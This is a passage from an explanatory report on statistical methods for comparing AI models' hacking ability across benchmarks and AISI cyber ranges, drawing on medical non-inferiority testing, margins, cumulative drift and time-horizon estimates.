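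The evaluator does not know the discordant share before testing, but can estimate a minimum from how often two runs of the same model disagree by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several AI agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies that any two of its runs had different results on about 22% of the tasks. For a stronger agent, which averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the figure is about 12%. Two successive models would probably disagree at least as often as two runs of one model, so 20% is a reasonable starting assumption.

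Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. The variance of the paired difference on a task is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's success rate. When the gap is small, this variance is almost the same as the discordant share. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65% on CyberGym, so by this rule about 23% of tasks will be discordant, which makes the minimum detectable difference 3.4 points. Reliably detecting the two-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 would require about 4,500 tasks. The rule comes from other kinds of benchmark, so a short trial with both models is a better guide if the evaluator can run one.

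The minimum detectable difference is most useful when calculated before the test. Afterwards, comparing an observed effect with it only restates the p-value, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) points out. But readers of a report that found nothing significant still need to know how large a difference the test could have detected. In that study of AI models editing code, a change in wording raised one model's score by 27.6 points, but the minimum detectable difference was 34.9 points, so the test could neither establish nor rule out a 27.6-point effect.

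### When more attempts help and when only more tasks do

If each model makes K attempts at every task, the formula becomes

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √((V + S ÷ K) ÷ n)

where V is the variance of the true gain from task to task, and S is the sum of the two models' average attempt variances. Extra attempts reduce only the part that comes from S. This is the sample-size formula from Miller, rearranged.

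How much the extra attempts help therefore depends on the kind of improvement. The table below compares three invented cases. In the first column of results, the success rate rises from 50% to 60% on every task (V = 0, S = 0.49). In the last, a tenth of all tasks go from never solved to always solved, and the two models always agree on the rest (V = 0.09, S = 0). The middle column is a mixture of the two (V = 0.05, S = 0.15), in which about 20% of tasks are discordant on single attempts.

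| Tasks × attempts | Small gain on every task | Mixture | New skill on a few tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 1 | 31 points | 20 points | 13 points |
| 40 × 5 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| 200 × 1 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| 40 × 20 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| 800 × 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The true gain is ten points in both the first and last columns. Twenty attempts at each of 40 tasks are enough to detect the general improvement. Repeated attempts don't help detect the new skill, because each model gets the same result on a task every time. The uncertainty in that case is whether the suite happens to contain unusually many tasks that need the skill, and only more tasks can reduce it.

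For the same number of runs, adding tasks is usually better than adding attempts per task, and never worse. Evaluators repeat tasks because good new ones are slow to build. Repeating tasks is also enough when the claim is only about the tasks tested, because V then drops out.

In Miller's worked example, making ten attempts instead of one at each of 198 questions cut the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Miller's value for V is slightly too high for the stated assumptions. The correct value gives 12.9 and 6.8.) Wang's measurements also favour repeated attempts, because when similar models were compared, random variation between attempts at the same question usually contributed more to the margin of error than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference typically had to reach about 8 points to be significant in a paired comparison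 with one attempt per problem, and 2 to 4 points with many attempts.

The benefit was much less consistent in the code-editing study, where models made 13 attempts at each of 36 tasks. In some cases, results on the same task were so similar that the 468 paired results carried as much information as 38 independent ones. In the best case, they carried as much information as 195 independent ones.

Detecting a very small difference takes many repeated runs, even for a claim about a fixed set of tasks. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, as for one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, detecting a two-point difference takes about nine full runs of the 500 tasks with each model, and a one-point difference takes about 35. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), on methods that automatically improve an agent's scaffold, reports a similar pattern on Terminal-Bench. Six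 independent runs per method were enough to detect a gap of 6.6 points, but a gap of 1.2 points required 181.

### Ten attempts at a cyber range

A cyber range is a single task that can take a model days, so evaluators have far fewer results. AISI has published results for three ranges: The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy.

The Last Ones has 32 steps and requires the model to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach the database, the model must scan the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar programs work. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

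AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The first solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and the later one in six. The first version did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office-network part of that range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

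The success rate on The Last Ones doubled from three in ten attempts to six in ten, but ten attempts per version are too few to show that the later version was better. Fisher's exact test is the usual way to compare two small sets of attempts at one task. (McNemar's test does not apply because it requires paired results, and one version's third attempt has no particular connection with the other's.) Fisher's test treats the total of nine successes in 20 attempts as fixed. If those successes were divided randomly between the two versions, the split would be at least as uneven as three and six 37% of the time (p = 0.37).

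With ten attempts each, only very large differences are significant at the 5% level.

| Predecessor's successes | Successes the new model needs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 1 of 10 | 7 | 0.02 |
| 2 of 10 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 3 of 10 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 4 of 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 5 of 10 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 6 or more | Impossible | |

A result of 0 against 4 is not quite significant, with p = 0.09. It would be significant in a one-sided test, which checks only for gains, with p = 0.04, but the evaluator has to choose that test before seeing the results.

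If the true success rates of the two Mythos versions were 30% and 60%, ten attempts with each would detect the difference only 12% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take just under 50 attempts with each version. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI put the cost of a range attempt with 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the Claude price, the comparison would cost about $8,000. A government institute or a developer can afford that, and the time available before a release may limit them more than the money.

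An evaluator who sees a promising but inconclusive result will be tempted to add attempts until it becomes significant. Checking for significance after each of five equal batches raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists from 5% to about 14%. The evaluator should fix the number of attempts in advance or use a sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold at each check.

Even 50 attempts at one range would not reduce the uncertainty about performance on other networks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents on a single costly task, detecting a model upgrade took about 21 runs of each model, and telling similar agents apart took roughly 39 to 113. The agents' gains shrank by two-thirds when measured on a later year than the one they had tuned on.

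### What a single success can prove

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can complete a range. The later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower three times, so it has this ability if at least one of those successes was genuine. Because this conclusion rests on so few runs, the evaluator should read the full record of each to check that the model did not benefit from a broken server or a flag left in view.

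The successes do not prove that the earlier version lacked the ability. If it also had ten attempts, comparing 0 successes with 3 gives p = 0.21. Ten straight failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%.

For a release decision, whether a model can do a task at all can matter more than whether it succeeds more often than its predecessor. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, an attacker who could retry after each failure would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

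More attempts also make the evaluator more likely to see a rare success. A model that completes a range 10% of the time has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The evaluator needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the network has no planted entry point.

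The network described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) has three separate Active Directory forests (groups of Windows computers and accounts under their own administrators), one each for corporate systems, management and research. The defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, software that watches each machine for malicious activity, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The model starts on a machine with standard hacking tools but no login details for the company's network. Its goal is to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, of the research domain's administrator account. AISI told the models this goal but gave them no hints about how to reach it.

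| Model | Solved | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempts | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is far too large to be due to chance. Even two failures against 11 successes would give p = 0.01. However, the result is specific to the limits AISI set. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

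The two Astra models' perfect scores could hide a large difference. A model with a true success rate of 80% would solve the range 11 times in a row about 9% of the time. If GPT-6 Astra's true rate were 80% and GPT-6.2 Astra's were 100%, a test of this size would miss the 20-point gap about five times in six, because GPT-6 Astra would have to fail at least four of its 11 runs for the difference to be significant. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Excluding that run is reasonable because the fault was unrelated to the model. Counting it as a failure would reduce the lower bound of GPT-6 Astra's interval to 62%.

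Several features of the test limit what these success rates mean. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, like an attacker who already had a foothold. This makes it much harder to see which model is better at getting in, though the comparison is not unfair if they all had the same access. AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test. No security staff or AI defenders watched the network, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

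The next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it, giving evaluators two results instead of one. If both Astra models still solve everything from inside but differ from outside, the new version will show a gap that the original could not.

### Time, tokens and cost per solution

When two models always succeed at a task, their completion times can still distinguish them. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median times for Zero Energy.

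| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per solution | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours | 64% |
| Median cost per solution | $429 | $168 | 61% |

These figures are the best evidence from this range that the newer model is stronger. They also show that the models would not have tied under a 24-hour limit. Within that time, GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in at least six of its 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in at most five of its 11. A shorter limit, between the times of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run and GPT-6 Astra's, might have shown a larger gap.

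GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost $50. This headline time should not be compared with the older model's median. The fastest time also tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so the two models' fastest times are comparable only when both have had about the same number of runs.

Token counts do not depend on server speed or prices, although models can divide text into tokens differently. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, so at least some of its solutions would have fit within the 100 million AISI allowed on The Last Ones.

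To calculate a margin of error for the difference in speed, an evaluator needs the time of every run. The evaluator can then use a rank test to check whether one model's times tend to be shorter than the other's, without assuming that the times follow a bell curve. A model that solves the range only when it happens to find a quick route will look fast if the evaluator takes the median of its successful runs alone. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, corrects for this by treating an unfinished run as one that would have taken longer than the time observed. The interrupted GPT-6 Astra run should be treated this way too. A long run is more likely to hit a fault than a short one, so leaving the interrupted run out probably makes GPT-6 Astra look slightly faster than it is.

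### Partial credit

Counting completed steps helps when few or no attempts reach the end. In ten attempts each at The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview finished three times and Opus 4.6 never did, a difference with p = 0.21. The six-step gap between the averages looks like stronger evidence.

The average number of steps completed adds less information than it seems to beyond the count of full solutions. Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. The three full solutions, which the simpler count already included, account for about 48 of Mythos Preview's 60 extra steps over Opus 4.6.

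Results also vary widely between attempts. Mythos Preview reached 32 steps in three attempts and averaged about 18 in the other seven, so the standard deviation of its results is at least 6.9 steps. If Opus 4.6's results varied as much, the 95% margin of error for the gap between the two models' averages is about 6.5 steps, slightly more than the gap itself. If Opus 4.6's results varied less, the gap could be statistically significant.

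Each attempt should contribute one score, because the steps within an attempt are not independent. AISI arranges the flaws in its ranges in sequence, so a model that fails to steal a password at step 12 may never get a chance at the 20 steps that follow. If every step counted as a separate observation, that one piece of bad luck would count as 21 failures. An evaluator who mistakenly counted this way would turn ten attempts at 32 steps into 320 observations per model, with success rates of 69% and 50%. The margin would shrink to about 2.4 steps and the p-value would be around one in a million, which would lead to a very different conclusion than scoring whole attempts.

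The size of a gain in steps also depends on how the designer divided up the attack. Suppose the predecessor always fails at step 18, which is difficult, and the new model completes that step and the ten easy ones after it. The average rises by 11 steps, although the model may have gained only one skill. Grouping steps into larger stages reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a stage can still contain one hard step and several easy ones. This applies to the nine milestones that McFadyen and colleagues used to score The Last Ones.

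Evaluators learn more by taking each difficult step separately and counting how many of the attempts that reached it got past it. If the predecessor reached step 18 in eight attempts and passed it in one, while the new model reached it in nine and passed it in seven, the evaluator has found where the new model improved. The numbers are small, though, and the attempts that reach a late step are not a random sample, since earlier choices may have left some models better placed than others.

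An evaluator can also start some attempts partway through the range. To test step 18, for example, the evaluator gives each model the same passwords and access that it would have obtained by the end of step 17. These attempts are shorter and cheaper, so the evaluator can run more of them, and they test late steps that some models would rarely reach by themselves. A few attempts from the beginning are still necessary, because a model that can complete every section separately may fail to keep track of a long attack.

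## Showing that a new model is not meaningfully stronger

Developers sometimes state that a new model is no better at hacking than its predecessor, and the EU's code of practice for advanced models relaxes some requirements for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one. Finding no significant difference between two models is weak evidence that the new one is no better, because a small test usually fails to detect a small gain.

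Suppose that the new model is truly five points better and that the two models get different results on 20% of tasks. A suite of 100 tasks would show no significant difference about 80% of the time, compared with about 1% of the time for a suite of 1,500. If a non-significant result counted as proof of safety, a developer could make its case more easily by using a smaller test.

Published claims that two models perform equally well often have this weakness. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, a version shrunk to run more cheaply, performed as well as the original. None of the claims came with a limit, stated in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equal, and none came with the task-by-task results a reader would need to check it.

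### The test that medicine uses

Drug researchers have a standard method for this problem, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). When a serious disease already has an effective treatment, it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one. They try to show that the new drug is not worse by more than an amount set before the trial, called the non-inferiority margin. They calculate a confidence interval for the existing drug's advantage and claim success only if the upper limit is below the margin. Researchers assume at the start that the new drug is unacceptably worse, so a small trial with a wide interval fails.

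The same test works for harm. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft, covers trials of "non-inferior safety", which aim to show that a treatment does not raise the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount. For hacking ability, the evaluator takes the paired difference D and its standard error, and the new model passes if

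D + z × standard error < margin

With z = 1.645, a model whose true gain equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing. Drug regulators usually use z = 1.96, which reduces the chance to 2.5%.

An equivalence test also checks the lower limit, so the difference must be small in both directions. A safety claim needs only the upper limit, but the evaluator should still investigate a large drop in the score, since refusals or a broken test setup could have caused it.

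For 80% power with one attempt per task, the test needs about

(z + 0.84)² × discordant share ÷ (margin − true gain)²

tasks. With a five-point margin, 20% discordant tasks, no true gain and z = 1.645, this comes to 495 tasks. Singh uses the same formula to plan two-sided equivalence tests, but there it gives only about 60% power, because the result can fail at either limit and each failure has a 20% chance.

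Most new models are at least slightly better than their predecessors, which makes the claim harder to establish.

| True gain (points) | Tasks needed to show a gain below 5 points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 1 | 770 |
| 2 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 3,100 |
| 4 | 12,400 |

If CyberGym's 1,507 tasks were independent, they would be just enough to show that a model with a true gain of two points has gained less than five. A developer whose model has gained four points will rarely be able to show that the gain is below five.

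### Four possible results

A result can be significant or not, and within the margin or not, which gives four combinations. In these invented examples, the margin is five points, 20% of tasks are discordant, and a model passes if the upper end of the 95% interval is below the margin.

| Tasks | Measured gain | 95% interval | Significantly better? | Gain shown to be below 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
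| 300 | 2 | −3.1 to 7.1 | No | No |
| 1,500 | 2 | −0.3 to 4.3 | No | Yes |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 10 | 1.5 to 18.5 | Yes | No |

The first result is inconclusive. The new model could be anywhere from slightly worse to seven points better, so the evaluator should report that the test was too small to tell. This will be common with the suites now in use.

The third result means that the gain is real but smaller than the margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how scaffolds affect safety scores, found this for a scaffold called ReAct. The change in the overall score was statistically significant (p = 0.017) but smaller than the margin of two points, which the researchers considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. When they tested the four benchmarks separately, however, they could show that the change was within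 the margin on only three.

An evaluator who cannot show equivalence within the chosen margin should not widen it afterwards. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared AI systems on 635 items with a five-point margin set in advance. A system built on GPT-5.3-chat was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin, but equivalence to Claude Opus 4.6 required a margin of seven points. The researchers therefore claimed only "near-parity" with Opus 4.6.

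### Checking that the test could have found a gain

A test that cannot detect improvement will make any new model look no stronger than the last. If two models both solved all of 1,000 easy tasks, the calculated upper limit for the gain would be well under one percentage point, even if the new model were much stronger on harder tasks. On Cybench, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tied at 100%, although Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits. Such a test lacks what drug researchers call assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference that exists.

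Careless testing has a similar effect. If server faults made 20% of both models' attempts fail, a true gain of six points would be measured as 4.8 points and could fall within a five-point margin. In drug trials, patients who switch treatments shrink the measured difference in the same way. This usually makes it harder to show that a drug is better, but it can make it easier to show that the drug is no worse (non-inferior). According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

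The European Medicines Agency regards a three-way trial, with a placebo group added, as the most direct check. The nearest equivalent for AI models is to include an older model known to be weaker. In the workflow study, which made this kind of comparison, the best system based on the older GPT-4.1 failed the test that the GPT-5.3-chat system passed.

Testing an older model shows only that the suite can separate models below the predecessor's level, but the safety claim is about ability above it. A more relevant check is to strengthen the predecessor, for instance with hints or a much larger token budget, and see whether its score rises. If it does not, a small gain for the new model on that suite is not reassuring.

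### How large a margin

In medicine, the margin often depends on the known benefit of the existing drug. When the FDA assessed reteplase, a treatment for heart attacks, earlier trials had shown that the existing drug, streptokinase, reduced the death rate by about 2.6 percentage points, and by at least 2.1. The FDA wanted the new drug to keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points.

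Hacking tests have no equivalent of a placebo effect that an evaluator could halve to set a margin. An evaluator could instead use a fraction of a gap that clearly mattered, such as the 23 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber. But the European Medicines Agency warns against justifying a margin as a fraction alone, because half of a very large effect may still be too much to lose. Half of the FrontierCyber gap would be 11 or 12 points, or about 26 more broken challenges in a suite of 226, which seems too large a difference to call unimportant.

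The scale used for the margin matters as much as its size. Score points are simple, but a five-point margin allows a success rate to rise from 50% to 55% or from 2% to 7%, and the second change more than triples an attacker's chances. For tasks that the predecessor rarely solves, it makes more sense to limit the ratio of the two models' success rates.

An evaluator could also limit the number of tasks that the new model can solve and the old one could not. For a few dangerous skills, such as escaping from a browser's sandbox, the limit might be zero. This rule would catch a new ability that is not visible in an average score, but ruling out a rare success takes many attempts, as it does with cyber ranges.

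Cost per success is useful once scores stop rising. On Zero Energy, where the two Astra models tied, the median cost fell by 61%. A rule that allowed a fall of at most 20% would have flagged the newer model. A price cut could also trigger it without any change in ability, but setting the limit in tokens avoids that problem.

Ideally, evaluators would set the margin by deciding how many additional successful attacks would be acceptable and estimating what increase in the score would produce that many. Nobody can yet make that estimate with much confidence. Asking security experts which gains would change their advice is a reasonable substitute, and the European Medicines Agency likewise recommends consulting experts when clinical evidence is sparse.

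Whichever scale the evaluator chooses, one margin for the overall score is not enough. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model and its original had identical accuracy, and in 128 of them the two models got different tasks right. A new model could similarly gain a dangerous skill and lose a harmless one without changing its overall score. Applying the margin to each skill separately would help detect this, but five skills would each need about 500 tasks. Even then, a model with no true gain in any skill would pass all five tests only a third of the time if the results were independent.

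Evaluators will therefore be tempted to choose a margin that their suite can meet. Under the assumptions of the 495-task example, FrontierCyber's 226 challenges could support a margin of about seven points, and the 22 tasks in Irregular's Atomic suite a margin of about 24 points. The European Medicines Agency's draft rejects choosing a margin this way. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out an important difference, the researchers should acknowledge that the trial cannot achieve its aim.

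Wide margins have been a problem in medicine. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, simulated 174 real trials under the assumption that 69% of the new treatments were at least slightly worse than the old ones. In the median trial, a treatment that passed still had a 56% chance of being worse, so passing was little reassurance. The odds are worse for AI evaluators, because developers are trying to make their models more capable.

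Evaluators can also report a result without choosing a margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the smallest margin that its data support. In the 300-task example above, this would be 7.1 points. Readers can then apply their own standards, but a decision-maker who has already seen the result may adjust the standard to fit it. The best practice is to fix a margin beforehand and publish the upper limit as well.

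### Weighing a missed gain against a false alarm

An evaluator can wrongly pass a model whose gain exceeds the margin or wrongly fail one whose gain does not. At the usual settings, an ordinary significance test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% and has a 20% chance of missing a gain of the size it was designed to detect. A non-inferiority test instead limits the chance of missing a gain at the margin to 5% and has a 20% chance of a false alarm when there is no true gain.

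That order suits a safety decision if missing a gain is worse than raising a false alarm. A missed gain could give attackers a stronger tool before defenders have prepared, and a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. But false alarms also do harm, because they delay releases and lead to restrictions that also block defenders, as GPT-6 Astra's default safeguards do.

A Bayesian analysis makes the trade-off explicit by giving the probability that the gain exceeds the margin. If a false alarm costs F and a missed gain costs M, the developer should treat the model as stronger whenever this probability is above

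F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a gain is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 10%. The usual 5% level implies that it is 19 times as bad.

In the 300-task example, the measured gain was two points and the standard error was about 2.6. With a neutral prior, there is a 12% chance that the true gain exceeds five points, so a developer with a 10% cut-off should treat the model as stronger. With 1,500 tasks and the same measured gain, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

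The prior can change the decision. If the analyst assumes that gains are centred on zero with a standard deviation of two points, the 12% falls to about 0.4%. Few people who have followed AI since 2023 would accept that assumption, but it would be easy to miss in a technical appendix. The FDA noted in 2016 that it had little experience of Bayesian non-inferiority trials for new drugs, and advised companies planning one to discuss it with the agency early. An AI developer should likewise agree the prior, and the relative weights of false alarms and missed gains, with an outside body before testing, because much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer while most of the harm from a missed gain falls on other people.

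### Small gains that add up

Suppose ten successive models each gain two points, and each comparison is precise enough to show that the gain is below a three-point margin. Every model passes, but the tenth is 20 points stronger than the model the first one replaced. At one release every nine weeks, this would take less than two years.

Drug researchers call the same pattern biocreep. A slightly less effective drug passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the comparison for the next drug. If this repeats, a new drug may eventually be no better than a placebo. The US Government Accountability Office's *New Drug Approval* (2010) explains that this can happen even if every trial is well designed, because none compares the new drug with a placebo.

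The accountability office found no evidence of biocreep in 18 drugs that the FDA had approved on the basis of non-inferiority trials, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010). It credited the FDA's practice of checking that each drug would be more effective than a placebo. FDA officials also told the office that later trials would usually keep the original comparison drug unless a newer one had proved superior.

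Medical devices may be a closer parallel to AI models. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the concern that manufacturers may test each generation of stents or artificial valves only against the previous one. The drift is more predictable with AI models than with drugs, where any decline is unintended. AI developers try to make each model more capable, and hacking ability tends to rise with general programming skill.

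Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. The margin was five points on each of two measures of accuracy. Each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. When the regulator compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended well below where they had started. Comparing each update with all earlier approved versions limited the decline.

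The simplest remedy for AI models is to compare each new model with a fixed reference, such as the last model that went through a full risk assessment. With a three-point margin, the second model in the example would already fail, because it is four points above the reference. Failing would not have to block the release, but it would require a new full assessment. If that assessment found the risk acceptable, the developer could adopt the new model as the reference.

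Feng and colleagues found that, after the software had improved, much worse updates could still pass under this approach because they were compared only with the poor original version. This matters less for a safety claim, since a model that stays close to the reference has a level of ability that somebody has already assessed. The practical difficulties are larger, because the developer has to keep the old model available and rerun it each time on tasks that are neither too hard for the old model nor too easy for the new one.

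The developer might instead set a cumulative budget, such as a total gain of five points between full assessments, and subtract each release's gain from it. However, adding up separate comparisons also adds up their errors. If ten independent comparisons each have a standard error of one point, their total has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a direct comparison with the reference is better when it is possible. The chance of wrongly passing at least one model also grows with each release, just as false positives build up over many suites. Feng and colleagues use a second budget to limit the expected number of bad approvals over a set period.

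Even a fixed reference misses changes that affect both models. If better scaffolds make the old model ten points more effective than at its release, and the new model benefits equally, the difference between them stays the same while attackers become more capable. Evaluators therefore also need an absolute test, like a placebo trial in medicine, perhaps every six months and whenever the budget runs out. It would check whether the current model can complete specified attacks, regardless of what its predecessor could do.

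### What number would have been too high?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on AI releases, thinks developers leave too much of this to judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's decisions about its risk thresholds as "a function of vibes". He says the company gathers data, sees the numbers go up a little, and then decides whether the model has crossed a line. In his biology example, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, and Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, and thinks most such decisions are good, but he asked what higher number would have changed this one. He wrote that "the frog continues to boil" and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

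The complaint applies equally to hacking tests. If a developer has not set a numerical threshold in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether a model met the standard or the developer changed the standard afterward.

The best argument against a fixed limit is that no single number should decide the question. Tests saturate within months, scores have wide margins of error, and their relation to real harm is uncertain. A published limit would also give developers a reason to stop looking for better scaffolds once a model scored just below it. Drug regulators such as the European Medicines Agency don't rely on one number either. The agency states that meeting the margin does not automatically lead to a favourable decision, because it considers the quality of the trial and all the other evidence on benefits and risks.

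But the FDA still requires researchers to fix the margin beforehand, and it applies its judgement in addition to that requirement. AI developers could do the same by setting a threshold that triggers an investigation and leaving the final decision to people. For example, a developer could commit to a full expert assessment if the upper limit of the estimated gain over a fixed reference exceeded five points on a named benchmark snapshot. The FDA also uses two margins. It is strict about the larger one, beyond which a drug may have no effect, and allows some flexibility when a trial narrowly misses the smaller one. A developer could similarly set a lower threshold that leads to more testing and a higher one that leads to stronger safeguards unless the developer publishes a reason for an exception. The commitment should also name a replacement test in case the first becomes saturated.

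## Combining results into one scale of cyber capability

Placing the results of many tests on a common scale lets evaluators keep comparing models after any one benchmark saturates. Pooling also reduces noise, because good luck on one suite partly cancels bad luck on another. If evaluators add release dates, they can check whether a small gain is larger than the usual progress over the same number of weeks.

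### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR introduced the method for software tasks. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

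Here t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which implies that β is roughly 0.6. If β were 1, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

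Failures on very short tasks can distort a model's estimated horizons because they flatten the whole curve. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails such tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model solved every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. A successor that differed only in making fewer careless mistakes would therefore look weaker at 50% and much stronger at 80%. METR found that using the same slope, β, for all models best predicted results on unseen tasks. A shared slope is also safer for measuring small differences, because it makes the ratio between two models' horizons the same at 50% and 80%.

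METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its time horizon estimates. Its confidence intervals often range from half the estimate to double it, and it calculates them separately for each model. Someone comparing two models should instead use a paired bootstrap, drawing the same tasks for both models in each round and recording the ratio of their time horizons.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that a horizon may add little to a plain success rate. This is largely right for two models that took the same tasks. If both have the same β, the model with the higher success rate under METR's task weights always has the longer horizon. The horizon gives readers a unit they can understand and plot over time, but no further evidence about which model is better.

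### AISI's horizons for hacking tasks

AISI applies the method to its CTFs, which it calls narrow cyber tasks, and reports 80% horizons. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

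Experts were timed completing a little over a third of the tasks. For the rest, AISI uses experts' estimates of how long each task would take. On its own task suite, METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and that even a single timed attempt could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

AISI estimates uncertainty intervals using a hierarchical bootstrap with 1,000 rounds, which resamples the tasks and then the runs within each task. It then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025 this gave a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The horizon grows by about 36% in nine weeks at the newer rate, compared with 20% at the older one. A gain that looked unusually large against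 the November trend could therefore be normal under the February estimate.

Because the curve rests on few models, AISI recalculated it leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result doesn't depend heavily on any one model. But this check cannot detect an error that affects all the models, such as a mistake in the human times. Suppose experts overestimate the length of long tasks so much that a recorded eightfold difference is really fourfold. Three recorded doublings would then be two real ones, and the true doubling time would be about seven months.

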